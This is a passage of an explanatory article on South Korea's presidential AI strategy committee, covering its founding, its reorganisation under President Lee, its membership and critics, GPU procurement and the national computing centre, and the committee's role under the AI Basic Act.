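# South Korea's presidential AI committee and its role in national AI strategy

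## What the committee is, where it came from and who sits on it

South Korea's presidential AI committee is a body of ministers and outside experts, chaired by the president, that sets the direction of government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Yoon Suk Yeol launched it as the National AI Committee in September 2024, and a year later President Lee Jae-myung replaced it with the larger National AI Strategy Committee. The new committee's official English name is the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy". Both presidents gave it the aim of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers, which Korean officials shorten to "AI G3".

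Korean presidents have long set up committees of this kind by presidential decree, an order that needs the cabinet's approval but no vote in the National Assembly. A president can create such a committee quickly, and the next president can replace it just as quickly, though the present one has also had a basis in statute since the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, took effect in January 2026. Its members deliberate on policy, settle disputes between ministries and pass resolutions that ministries should follow, but they do not run the programmes or hold the budgets. When the committee published the government's AI spending as a single list in March 2026, Digital Today put the total at 9.9 trillion won, spread over 741 projects in 41 ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs most of the big projects.

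The committee's members adopted a framework for AI legislation on 6 November 2026. According to the Electronic Times article *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026), they did so because 477 bills mentioning AI had reached the current National Assembly in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. Under the framework, ministries are to consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they draft a new one, but Assembly members can still file any bill.

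### Forerunners and founding

Several earlier bodies had done parts of this job. Moon Jae-in's government set up the Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee in 2017 to advise on AI and other digital technologies. By its third term, in 2020, the committee had 20 private members and six from government, according to Bu's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*. Moon's government also adopted a National Strategy for AI in December 2019. Yoon, who took office in 2022, preferred his own Digital Platform Government Committee, which worked on joining up different ministries' data and online services.

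The science ministry started the committee's direct predecessor, an AI strategy council, in April 2024. Its two chairs were the science minister and Yeom Jaeho, president of Taejae University. Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* describes a body of 23 private experts and seven senior officials that offered suggestions and advice for the science ministry and other ministries to develop and carry out. South Korea's president did not chair the council, and the science minister was the only minister on it.

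Yoon's cabinet approved the decree for the National AI Committee on 30 July 2024. Asia Economy's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'* reports that the committee could have up to 45 members, and that the president would appoint its private members for two years and pick the vice chair from among them. The committee was to "deliberate and coordinate" on AI policy, research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centres, regulation and ethics. The April council became part of it.

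The committee was launched on 26 September 2024 in the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) records that Yoon chaired the committee and appointed Yeom vice chair. The other members were 30 private members, ten members of ministerial rank, a deputy director of the National Security Office and the president's senior secretary for science and technology, who acted as the committee's secretary. Five subcommittees covered technology and innovation; industry and the public sector; talent and infrastructure; law and regulation; and safety and trust. Their heads were three professors, a lawyer and the former chairman of the Digital Platform Government Committee. No company executive headed a subcommittee,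 but the chief executive of the chipmaker SK Hynix presented the private sector's investment plans at the first meeting, alongside the science minister and a vice minister of industry.

### Martial law and the "paralyzed" committee

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, ten weeks after the committee's launch. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and Lee won the election that followed in June. The committee had no elected president to chair it for almost half a year. In July 2025, Asia Economy's *National AI Committee to Draw the 'Big Picture' for AI Policy* reported that the crisis had "paralyzed" the committee's functions.

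That is hard to reconcile with what happened on 20 February 2025, when Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and then also acting president, chaired the committee's third meeting, with about 40 people present. Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held* gives a full agenda. The science ministry presented a plan to secure 18,000 high-performance GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by the first half of 2026, and to pick an elite team that would build a world-class language model with state support. The Ministry of SMEs and Startups presented a plan for AI start-ups, and the Personal Information Protection Commission presented one for opening up data. The subcommittees were still at work. The committee held three meetings in under five months, while its successor, the National AI Strategy Committee, took fourteen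 months to reach its third plenary. The language model project continued under another name after Yoon's government ended.

Still, the report is partly right, though "leaderless" seems closer to the truth than "paralyzed". Ministries had written all three plans. Venture Square's account describes presentations followed by a discussion, and gives no sign that the members reconciled rival plans or changed any of them. Choi was a stand-in whose government might have only weeks left, and nobody at the meeting could promise that the next government would keep to what he said.

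### Lee's reorganisation

Lee had promised during his campaign to strengthen the committee and use it to lead AI policy himself. His government first proposed to amend Yoon's decree but then wrote a new one, which took effect on 4 September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025), the new decree ended the terms of all the old members at once, but kept their earlier resolutions valid and moved the support staff and their budget to the new body.

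The law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two bodies point by point. The table combines that comparison with Asia Economy's reporting on the ministries.

| | National AI Committee (2024) | National AI Strategy Committee (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | One | Three |
| Private vice chair | Not full-time | Full-time |
| Government side | Seven ministers (finance, education, science, foreign affairs, interior, culture, industry) and the heads of three commissions | Adds the ministers of defence, health and welfare, environment, labour, and small business; drops the Korea Communications Commission and the Digital Platform Government Committee |
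| Tasks | Major AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus the national vision and long-term strategy, coordination of ministries' policies and projects, and checks on how ministries carry them out and with what results |
| Council of chief AI officers | None | Vice ministers from the member ministries and deputy heads of local governments |

Shin & Kim's lawyers read this as a move from giving advice to real control. The change in coordination is smaller than it looks in the table, because Yoon's decree already included that word. The real change is that the new committee checks results, so a ministry that promises it something must later account for it. The old decree did not require this.

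Lee opened the committee on 8 September 2025. At that first meeting, the members set deadlines for a national AI plan and for the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act, and agreed to reopen the bidding for a national computing centre (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*). Eight subcommittees followed within days, with 33 private members of the committee and 52 other experts spread across them, according to Asia Economy's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*. By May 2026 there were ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force, and Digital Today reported about 300 subcommittee meetings and two plenaries. A steering committee meets every two weeks, according to Digital Today's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair*. Most of the work evidently happens there and in the subcommittees. About 60 people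 attended the November 2026 plenary, which the vice chair ran in place of the president.

The committee's structure is changing again. In September, 안 (2026) reported in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* that the vice chair wanted to organise the work around projects with a definite product instead of subcommittees. In November, the committee approved seven new task forces.

### Who else runs AI policy

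In June 2025, three months before he opened the new committee, Lee created the post of senior presidential secretary for AI future planning, or AI secretary, in his own office. Ahn (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* that the first AI secretary was Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at the internet company Naver. At the same time, Lee chose Bae Kyung-hoon of LG AI Research as science minister. One person in the industry told Asia Economy in July 2025 that, because an AI secretary already oversaw policy, the committee might be unable to really coordinate ministries when they disagreed, and could become a formality unless influential people ran it.

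Each ministry names a vice minister as its chief AI officer, and the council of chief AI officers shares plans, sorts out overlaps and monitors what each ministry has done. Under the decree, the president picks the council's chair from among the committee's members. He picked the AI secretary, so the vice ministers who have to carry out the committee's decisions meet under a member of the president's staff rather than the committee's full-time vice chair. According to Ha in Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026), most of the sharp disagreements are resolved in this council. It had met four times by May 2026.

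Bae, the science minister, is one of the committee's vice chairs. Since October 2025 the science minister has also been a deputy prime minister, which puts Bae above the other ministers whose AI projects he would like to steer. The government also created another forum for science policy, made up of about 20 ministers and senior officials with science and technology portfolios, which first met on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025).

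In *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, the ZDNet Korea reporter 장 (2026) described the usual division of roles: the presidential office coordinates ministries, the committee develops long-term strategy, and the science ministry handles execution. 장 also reported an industry concern that the same project could be reviewed in several places if the committee got involved in details or the presidential office got involved in execution.

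Ha, by then the committee's vice chair, described the division of roles differently at his inaugural press conference on 31 August, which 최 and 안 (2026) reported for iNews24 in *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*. He called the AI secretary's office a staff organisation and the committee an "executing" one, which would lead large projects that no single ministry could manage alone. But the committee does not seem to execute much, since he also told reporters that the science ministry would plan any new state project to build frontier AI models, and that discussion would start from its proposal.

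Ha named two ways to make ministries listen to the committee. One is the yearly evaluation of government performance, which now includes marks for AI work. The other is the budget, since the committee can review AI spending and give an opinion before the Ministry of Planning and Budget decides. Both give the committee some influence, but only through other bodies' decisions. A ministry that is content with a poor mark, or that has the budget officials on its side, can presumably hold out against the committee.

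### The people, and a gap of four months

Lim Moon-young was the first full-time vice chair. He and Ha held their respective posts until the spring of 2026, when both left to run in parliamentary by-elections. Ha left in April and lost in Busan. Lim resigned on 12 May to run in Gwangju, and by September he was a member of the National Assembly. Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) reported that Bae (whose name the English translation gets wrong) took over as standing vice chair while remaining a minister and deputy prime minister.

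The government was slow to name replacements. In early August, 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, reported in the Electronic Times that people in companies and universities were concerned that the long absence was weakening the push for AI G3. Bae filled in as the committee's head throughout. 최 and 안 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*, reported that on 31 August Ha credited Bae with keeping the committee's tasks moving. Asked the same day about the committee's shortcomings, Ha said that tasks needing quick work had not advanced enough while the leadership was missing. Both remarks could be true if routine business continued while anything that needed a fresh decision waited.

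President Lee filled both posts on 30 August. Ha returned, this time as standing vice chair of the committee, a job of ministerial rank according to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). The new AI secretary is Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament for the small Rebuilding Korea Party who had worked at Google and drafted AI bills in the Assembly. MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026) reports that the president also created a secretary post for "megaproject" implementation, held by Lee Won-ju, an energy official.

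The president's chief of staff justified Ha's return by citing his expertise and his part in launching the committee. Others called it a revolving door, and Ha replied that results would settle the matter. Kim (2026), in *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief*, reported that observers saw Lee Hae-min's appointment as an attempt to mend relations between the president's Democratic Party and her own after months of quarrelling over a merger. Her duties also extend well beyond AI to biotechnology, climate technology and energy, so the committee may have more room to act than it did when Ha held her post.

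### Whose voices are missing

Civil society groups have objected to this set-up almost from the start of Lee's term. In July 2025, five of them issued a joint statement criticising the priority on promoting AI. In January 2026, 17 organisations commented on the committee's draft national AI plan. One of their complaints, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026), was the lack of a democratic framework for governing AI.

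The most specific criticism of the membership comes from Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, a research group in Seoul. In an interview in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), she said that the committee had very few representatives of citizens and workers, and that about 80 percent of its members were men. She also said that the gender equality ministry and the Fair Trade Commission, which regulates competition, were largely absent, and that in practice the science ministry ran the committee almost entirely. As an example of the result, she cited the national plan's proposal for care robots for elderly people at home. In her view, officials treated this as a matter for the robotics industry and hardly asked whether it would improve care.

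Lee's decree did add the ministers of health, labour and environment, whom Yoon's had left out. Chang responds that a seat or a written opinion counts for little while ministries responsible for industry lead the process, and that consultation is often a formality. Her remark about the science ministry appeared in early June 2026, three weeks after its minister took over the day-to-day running of the committee, and it was truer then than it had been under Lim. But the backgrounds of the people at the top do support her point about industry, since Ha came from Naver and Bae from LG, and both companies build their own AI models.

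Ha, while he was AI secretary, and members of the committee's social subcommittee met with critics, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and Lawyers for a Democratic Society, Digital Today reported. The subcommittee held another session on the draft plan, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society*. By September 2026 the committee also had a subcommittee on AI and democracy, which planned a prototype "AI Public Forum", according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*. These steps don't resolve Chang's objection about who gets a seat, because the president appoints the private members and groups that attend a hearing get no vote.

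## Computing power, chips and private investment

The most concrete promise at the committee's launch in September 2024 was a National AI Computing Center. The government and private partners would spend 2 trillion won (about 1.5 billion US dollars) on more than 2 exaflops of computing power, or 2 billion billion calculations a second. The presidential office said this was 15 times the country's existing capacity and equal to 30,000 H100s, then one of Nvidia's top GPUs, according to Daum's *Korea sets goal to become one of top three AI leaders* (2024).

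South Korea needed more AI chips. In 2023 the whole country had about 2,000 H100s, while Meta alone had 150,000. These figures come from *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), the plan that the National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) adopted that February. The plan also compares two training runs. A Korean company took 120 days to train a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 512 H100s. A foreign company, evidently Meta, trained a model more than twelve times as large in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s.

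Yoon's office had spoken of two centres, according to Daum's *Korea Inc. to invest W65tr in AI in 4 years* (2024), but by January 2025 the science ministry was planning only one, for about the same money. It would have the equivalent of at least 15,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 does roughly twice as much AI work as an H100, so 15,000 B200s could still come close to the original figure.

### The tender that drew no bids

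The ministry wanted a jointly owned public-private company to build and run the centre. The public and private partners would each invest up to 200 billion won over six years, and the company would borrow the rest from state-backed lenders and commercial banks. The ministry opened the tender in January 2025 and expected to set up the company by October and the centre by 2027. Nobody bid in the first round in May or the second in June.

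BizHankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* gives the companies' side. The state would hold 51 percent, so firms would supply about half the capital but could be outvoted on every decision. A buyback clause obliged them to buy the state's shares whenever the government asked, possibly at well above market value and while their cash was tied up in the project. The government might also classify the jointly owned company as a public institution because of its state funding. Up to half of the centre's chips also had to be Korean by 2030.

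By August, ministry officials were working on easier terms: a state share below 49 percent, a softer buyback clause and perhaps no quota for Korean chips. They eventually conceded far more on ownership. Public money makes up 29 percent of the company's capital, or 116 billion of 400 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Easier terms do not address a further problem raised by Baek Eun-kyung, a professor at Ewha Womans University, who told BizHankook that the country lacked people who know how to build and run such systems.

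The committee had little to do with the tender's failure or the revision of its terms. The ministry opened the tender four weeks before Yoon's committee endorsed the project in February 2025, and it was already rewriting the terms when Lee's committee agreed in September to reopen the bidding.

The third tender closed on 21 October 2025 with one bid, as Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam* reported. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, led a consortium that included Naver Cloud, Kakao and the telecoms company KT, and it offered a site in Haenam, on the south-western coast. Because so many of the likely rivals had joined the same bid, the ministry had no competing bidder to use as leverage. It had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but it named the consortium its preferred negotiating partner only in March 2026, as Yoo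 (2026) reported in *Samsung SDS consortium advances in bid*. It announced the final contract on 11 May. In June, the government, the state-backed National Growth Fund and the consortium founded the joint company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), as 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. Construction began on 3 August.

In December 2026, more than two years after the promise, the centre is under construction. KOACC is due to finish it, with 15,000 advanced AI chips, by 2028. Han (2026) reports in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* that KOACC plans to offer some capacity in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre.

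Even the figure of 15,000 GPUs is not fixed. On the day of the groundbreaking, ministry officials told reporters that it was a target from the original plan and that the B200, on which Samsung SDS had based its bid, was only one possibility (Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026)). This flexibility is reasonable, since chips date quickly. I find it more worrying that KOACC and its member companies still have to negotiate how much of the capacity will go to public users. The ministry says only that it is considering priority for government projects and research. It has promised discounts and vouchers to universities and small firms, but these will be of little use if the companies take up the capacity first.

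### GPUs that the state buys itself

The centre would not be ready in time for companies that wanted to train models in 2025, so the plan of February 2025 also called for 10,000 GPUs within the year. The ministry estimated that a team building its own model needs about 2,000 H100s, so ten companies using them for half a year each would need 10,000. It expected to pay 0.8 trillion won, or 80 million won per GPU.

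Two months later, the ministries' joint follow-up paper of April 2025 put the estimate at 1.46 trillion won. That is 146 million won per GPU, or very roughly 100,000 dollars. The new sum includes servers and a system for running the GPUs together, which probably explains much of the difference. Renting was also expensive. The ministries set aside 157.6 billion won to rent at least 2,000 GPUs for the model teams in 2025, or almost 79 million won each.

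Under the purchase scheme, cloud companies compete for the contract, buy the GPUs with state money and install them in their own data centres, but a state agency owns them. The first round covered 10,104 GPUs, of which 7,848 were B200s and the rest H200s, an improved H100. *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (최, 2026) reported that the ministry had issued a second tender for 2026, worth about 2 trillion won and open to foreign companies. The second tender also covers Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the B200's.

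In the AI Action Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2028, the committee set the science ministry a larger target, to secure at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. But the plan's background text on the same item (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026) gives 2030 as the government's date, and the ministry was still using that date in August 2026. The ministry seems to be working to its own deadline rather than the committee's.

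At the 2025 price, 50,000 GPUs would cost 7.3 trillion won, almost three quarters of the government's 2026 AI budget. The state won't have to pay all of that, because KOACC will borrow most of the money for the centre's 15,000 chips, which would make up 30 percent of the total. Including the building, the centre would cost 160 to 167 million won per chip, depending on whether its total cost is 2.4 or 2.5 trillion won. The table shows where most of the 50,000 GPUs could come from.

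| Source | GPUs | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First state purchase (2025 budget) | 10,104 | Divided among 215 projects |
| Vera Rubin GPUs for frontier models | More than 10,000 | Secured, according to the committee |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | Under construction, due by 2028 |
| National supercomputer no. 6 | About 8,500 | Planned to start in the first half of 2026, mainly for science |

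That comes to about 44,000, if the ministry counts all four.

### What the Nvidia deal consists of

Nvidia announced on 31 October 2025, during the APEC summit in Gyeongju, that it would supply about 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. Up to 50,000 each were for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and up to 60,000 were for Naver.

The companies account for 210,000 of the 260,000 GPUs, or 81 percent. Choi Hyung-doo, an opposition lawmaker, cited the same percentage in October 2026 when he argued that most of the 260,000 were purchases that companies had announced for themselves, according to 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. The government counts its own GPUs as secured once it has a contract or an order, even if they have not arrived, so "secured" in the table above may mean only that the GPUs are under contract or on order. The clearest record of chips in use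 is for the 10,104 from the first state purchase, for which the government had proposed the budget half a year before the Nvidia deal.

### Idle chips

According to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs were in use in September 2026, which left almost 4,900 idle. 남 and 한 (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, found that 70 percent of the GPUs in a separate state programme for high-performance computing ran at less than half their capacity. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a team may need its chips at full power one month and hardly at all the next.

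The Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association had warned of this in February 2026. As Hwang reported in Digital Today, the association argued that GPUs last only three to five years, that demand was too small for the number on order, and that expensive equipment could end up as scrap. It wanted public bodies to become the first big customers for Korean AI, with an obligation to use it in administration and defence. The association has a commercial interest in this remedy because its members would be the sellers, but the figures support its warning about waste. Spread over three to five years, the 1.46 trillion won comes to between 290 and 490 billion won a year, and at September's rate of use, nearly half of that would pay for unused capacity.

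Ha Jung-woo took a very different view on 8 September, calling the supply of GPUs the most effective result of the committee's first year in Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*. He said that start-up founders who had struggled to get GPUs were now very pleased. Shin Jin-woo, a KAIST professor who heads the committee's technology and infrastructure subcommittee, said that his side had developed a robot model better than Nvidia's that year, and asked for more GPUs.

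Ha may well be right about the founders, and the association about the waste. If some teams want more chips while thousands stand idle, the problem is how the ministry allocates them. The Action Plan supports this explanation. In it, the committee asked the ministry to survey the country's GPUs by mid-2026 and to plan how to allocate the state's own by the end of that year, well after the first 10,000 had gone to projects. Still, the usage figures are the better guide to whether the money was well spent, because they cover everyone who received GPUs, while Ha offered impressions from some recipients.

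### Korean chips

South Korea makes much of the world's memory but buys its GPUs abroad. Several Korean firms design neural processing units (NPUs), specialised AI chips that might replace some of those GPUs. In February 2025 the committee set a target of 50 percent Korean chips in the centre by 2030. By April the ministries were describing the target as "up to" 50 percent, and by August they were discussing whether to drop the condition for bidders. According to Asia Business Daily, the final contract includes an area for testing NPUs that are not yet on the market and, later, a zone where proven ones will serve paying customers, but the article gives no percentage for Korean chips.

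The 50 percent target was doubtful from the start. The committee adopted it after the government had cut the research behind it by more than half. The government's main research programme for replacing Nvidia GPUs with Korean chips received 403.1 billion won of the 940.5 billion requested, because domestic NPUs fell short of expectations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy*. Reviewers also objected that the programme had no plan for chips that can train models, as opposed to running finished ones. The committee's plan of February 2025 already lists the programme at the lower figure.

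The surviving plans are more modest and probably more realistic. The ministries' 2025 supplementary budget proposal raised spending on trials of Korean AI chips from 29.8 to 75.2 billion won. The Action Plan calls for a scheme for adopting Korean chips by the end of 2026 and for purchases in stages up to 2030, but again sets no share. 한 (2026) reported in September, in *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*, that the government would run civil servants' AI tools on Korean NPUs and compare their speed and cost with those of GPUs. The industry association had recommended much the same division of labour, with Nvidia chips for training and Korean chips for services. Bae, the science minister, said in August that racks full of foreign GPUs do not make an AI data centre, and promised more support for trials in real ones (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원"*). Unlike a quota,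 the comparison on civil servants' tools should show whether the chips are good enough.

### Sites and electricity

Both governments have tried to steer data centres away from the Seoul region, where most of them are located and where land and spare grid capacity are scarce. Some early measures were small. In April 2025 the government changed a harbour rule so that data centres could be built in port districts. Ministries also advised local authorities to ignore server rooms when calculating how many lifts a building needs, and to ask for no more than the legal minimum spending on art.

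Electricity matters far more. Large users must pass an assessment of their effect on the grid, and the February 2025 plan proposed that this assessment favour data centres outside the capital region. The government promised to cut the procedure for the computing centre from at least 150 days to at most 60. In the Action Plan, the committee asked the climate ministry to vary the assessment by region, include AI data centres in the national electricity plan, and work out by mid-2026 how to link them with renewable power plants.

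Haenam suits this policy well because it has land and renewable energy, and the county issued the permits within a month. The centre will start with 40 megawatts, which the state-run utility KEPCO and the local authorities have confirmed, and should later grow to 80, according to 한 (2026), *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*. Samsung plans to invest 17 trillion won in AI data centres at the same development, including this one.

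Shin's subcommittee lists legal incentives for data centres outside the capital region among its results for the year. This presumably refers to the special act on AI data centres, which takes effect in March 2027. By then KOACC will have been building for seven months, so the act will matter mainly for later projects.

### From 65 trillion won to the megaprojects

At the committee's launch in 2024, companies pledged to invest 65 trillion won in AI by 2027, and Yoon's office indicated that they would probably get tax benefits in return. The benefits followed in March 2025, when the National Assembly added AI to the list of national strategic technologies. This entitles companies to tax credits of 30 to 50 percent on research and 15 to 35 percent on investment.

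Lee's government announced much larger sums on 29 June 2026 as part of three "megaprojects" covering semiconductors, AI in robots and machines, and data centres. Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) adds up the government's figures to 1,461 trillion won over ten years or more. The total consists of 800 trillion for four memory-chip plants in the south-west, 550 trillion for data centres, 81 trillion for packaging advanced memory chips and 30 trillion for semiconductor research. The robot project has targets, such as putting at least 1,000 AI robots a year into factories, but no separate amount in this total.

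The two announcements are hard to compare. The data centres alone would cost more than eight times the whole 2024 pledge, but over a longer period. More than 60 percent of the new total is for making chips, which Korean companies would be doing in any case. Almost all of it is private money, and the government is to provide electricity, water, land and fast permits.

It is also unclear how much of the investment is new. Samsung and SK together announced 4,755 trillion won, more than three times the government's figure, but Samil PwC notes that this includes some earlier investment and partly overlaps with the government's figure. The largest item is Samsung's 2,030 trillion won for its sites in Pyeongtaek and Yongin. In Yongin, the government wants Samsung's last plants finished seven years sooner than planned and SK's twelve years sooner, so at least part of the investment is an existing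 plan brought forward. The south-western plants and the giant data centres look more like additions. SK, the energy group GS and Naver are to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres in a first stage that starts operating in 2029. The country's data centres now total about 2.6 gigawatts, and the centre in Haenam will begin with 0.04. Getting the electricity on time may matter more than the size of any pledge.

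The committee's part in the megaprojects seems small. Shin's subcommittee says that it got Korean NPUs into the data centre plan.

Nobody seems to have publicly tracked the 65 trillion won in private investment. The February 2025 plan required ministries to report to the committee every six months, and Lee's decree lets the committee check their results, but neither covers what companies do with their own money. Tracking it now would be difficult because the companies' totals for 2026 mix earlier plans with new ones. The new sums may be better tracked, since Lee's office has a secretary responsible for carrying out the megaprojects.

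## The committee's part in the AI Basic Act

Work on a general AI law began almost five years before the committee existed. Moon's government put the law on its agenda in December 2019, and the science ministry had one of its agencies draft it. Lawmakers filed eleven versions in the 2020–2024 National Assembly. A subcommittee merged them in February 2023, but the merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the failure largely to a clause under which the state would allow new AI first and regulate it later. Civil society groups campaigned against the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

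The next Assembly did delete it. Its science committee merged 19 new bills into one on 26 November 2024. According to Shin & Kim, Yoon's party had filed five of them, the opposition had filed twelve, and the two sides had filed two jointly. Yoon declared martial law a week later, and the Assembly voted to impeach him on 14 December. Its judiciary committee still approved the bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the parties did not quarrel over the bill, and only civil society organisations criticised it.

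The parties agreed more on passing the bill quickly than on what it should contain. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports disagreements over the law's scope and over copyright in training data, and objections to a late addition that let the science ministry investigate companies. The ministry answered that further legislation could follow. The judiciary committee's chair also wanted to pass the bill first and amend it later.

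Park does not include Yoon's committee among the groups that shaped the law. The committee was three months old when the Assembly voted, and the science ministry had been working on the text for years.

### What the statute gives the committee

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later. Before it did, Lee replaced the committee it named. The Assembly therefore passed a first amendment on 30 December 2025, which wrote his reorganisation into the Act (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. A future president who wants to abolish the committee will need the Assembly to change the law.

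Articles 6 to 12 of the amended Act cover the committee and related bodies. Under Article 6, the science minister draws up a national AI master plan with other ministries every three years, and the committee approves it. The government listed the first plan, however, as a project led by the committee, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a September 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

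Articles 7 and 8 place the committee under the president and let it deliberate and decide on the plan, on research and investment strategy, and on which AI regulations need improving. When it recommends a change to a law or system, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to make the change. This is the committee's strongest power over ministries, but a ministry that disagrees could presumably write a slow or weak plan.

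Article 9 deals with members' conflicts of interest. Article 10 allows the committee to set up subcommittees, special committees and groups of advisers. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center, which gives technical support for the master plan, studies the social and economic effects of AI, and forecasts what new laws the country may need. Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute.

Most of the power over companies lies elsewhere in the Act, and it belongs to the science ministry.

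| Task | Committee | Science ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year master plan | Approves it | Draws it up with other ministries |
| Changes to AI laws and rules | Recommends them | Must plan the improvement when the recommendation concerns its own rules |
| Enforcement decree and guidelines | Discussed the draft decree | Drafts them |
| Duties for high-impact AI | Can add to the list by resolution | Sets the details and confirms, on request, whether a system counts |
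| Investigations, orders to correct or suspend, fines | No role | Carries them out |

Article 34 lists what a company must do when it provides high-impact AI. The last item covers any other safety and trustworthiness measure that the committee decides on, so on paper the committee can add to companies' duties without new legislation from the Assembly. It does not seem to have tried. The ministry's January 2026 guideline sets out duties under the other five items but none under this one.

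### What companies have to do

High-impact AI means AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the Act names. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear plants, transport, hiring, loans, public services and school assessment, among others. Its providers must manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records.

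Providers of generative AI must label its output. If the output is a realistic fake, such as a video of an event that never happened, people must be able to recognise the label without special software.

Separate safety duties apply to AI systems that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose broad and serious risks. According to Park, no Korean model had reached the calculation threshold by early 2026, though estimates put a few American models above it.

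The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), roughly a fifth of what the government budgeted per GPU in April 2025.

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the law that now provides for it. South Korea was a founding member of the international network of such institutes, which first met that November. The Korean institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and reports to the science ministry. Its legal tasks are to analyse AI risks, develop standards and techniques for evaluating safety, and cooperate with other countries.

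In January 2025 the ministry assigned the institute to prepare the guideline on safety duties for the largest models. No Korean model was above the threshold when the guideline came out a year later, so at first it mattered only to foreign companies.

ITIF considers training computation a poor predictor of risk and wants the Assembly to drop the threshold. It would instead expand the institute's role to include testing models already in use in high-impact sectors, monitoring failures and publishing its findings. Park also doubts the threshold, because it leaves out computation at the time of use, which now gives models much of their ability.

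The institute's results can reach the committee indirectly through the science minister, who is one of the vice chairs, but the committee does not direct the institute's work.

### The enforcement decree and the year without fines

On the day the Act passed, the science ministry said it planned to have the detailed rules ready early, in the first half of 2025. It gathered about 80 experts in January 2025 to help write them. The draft decree reached the committee only on 8 September, at the first meeting under Lee.

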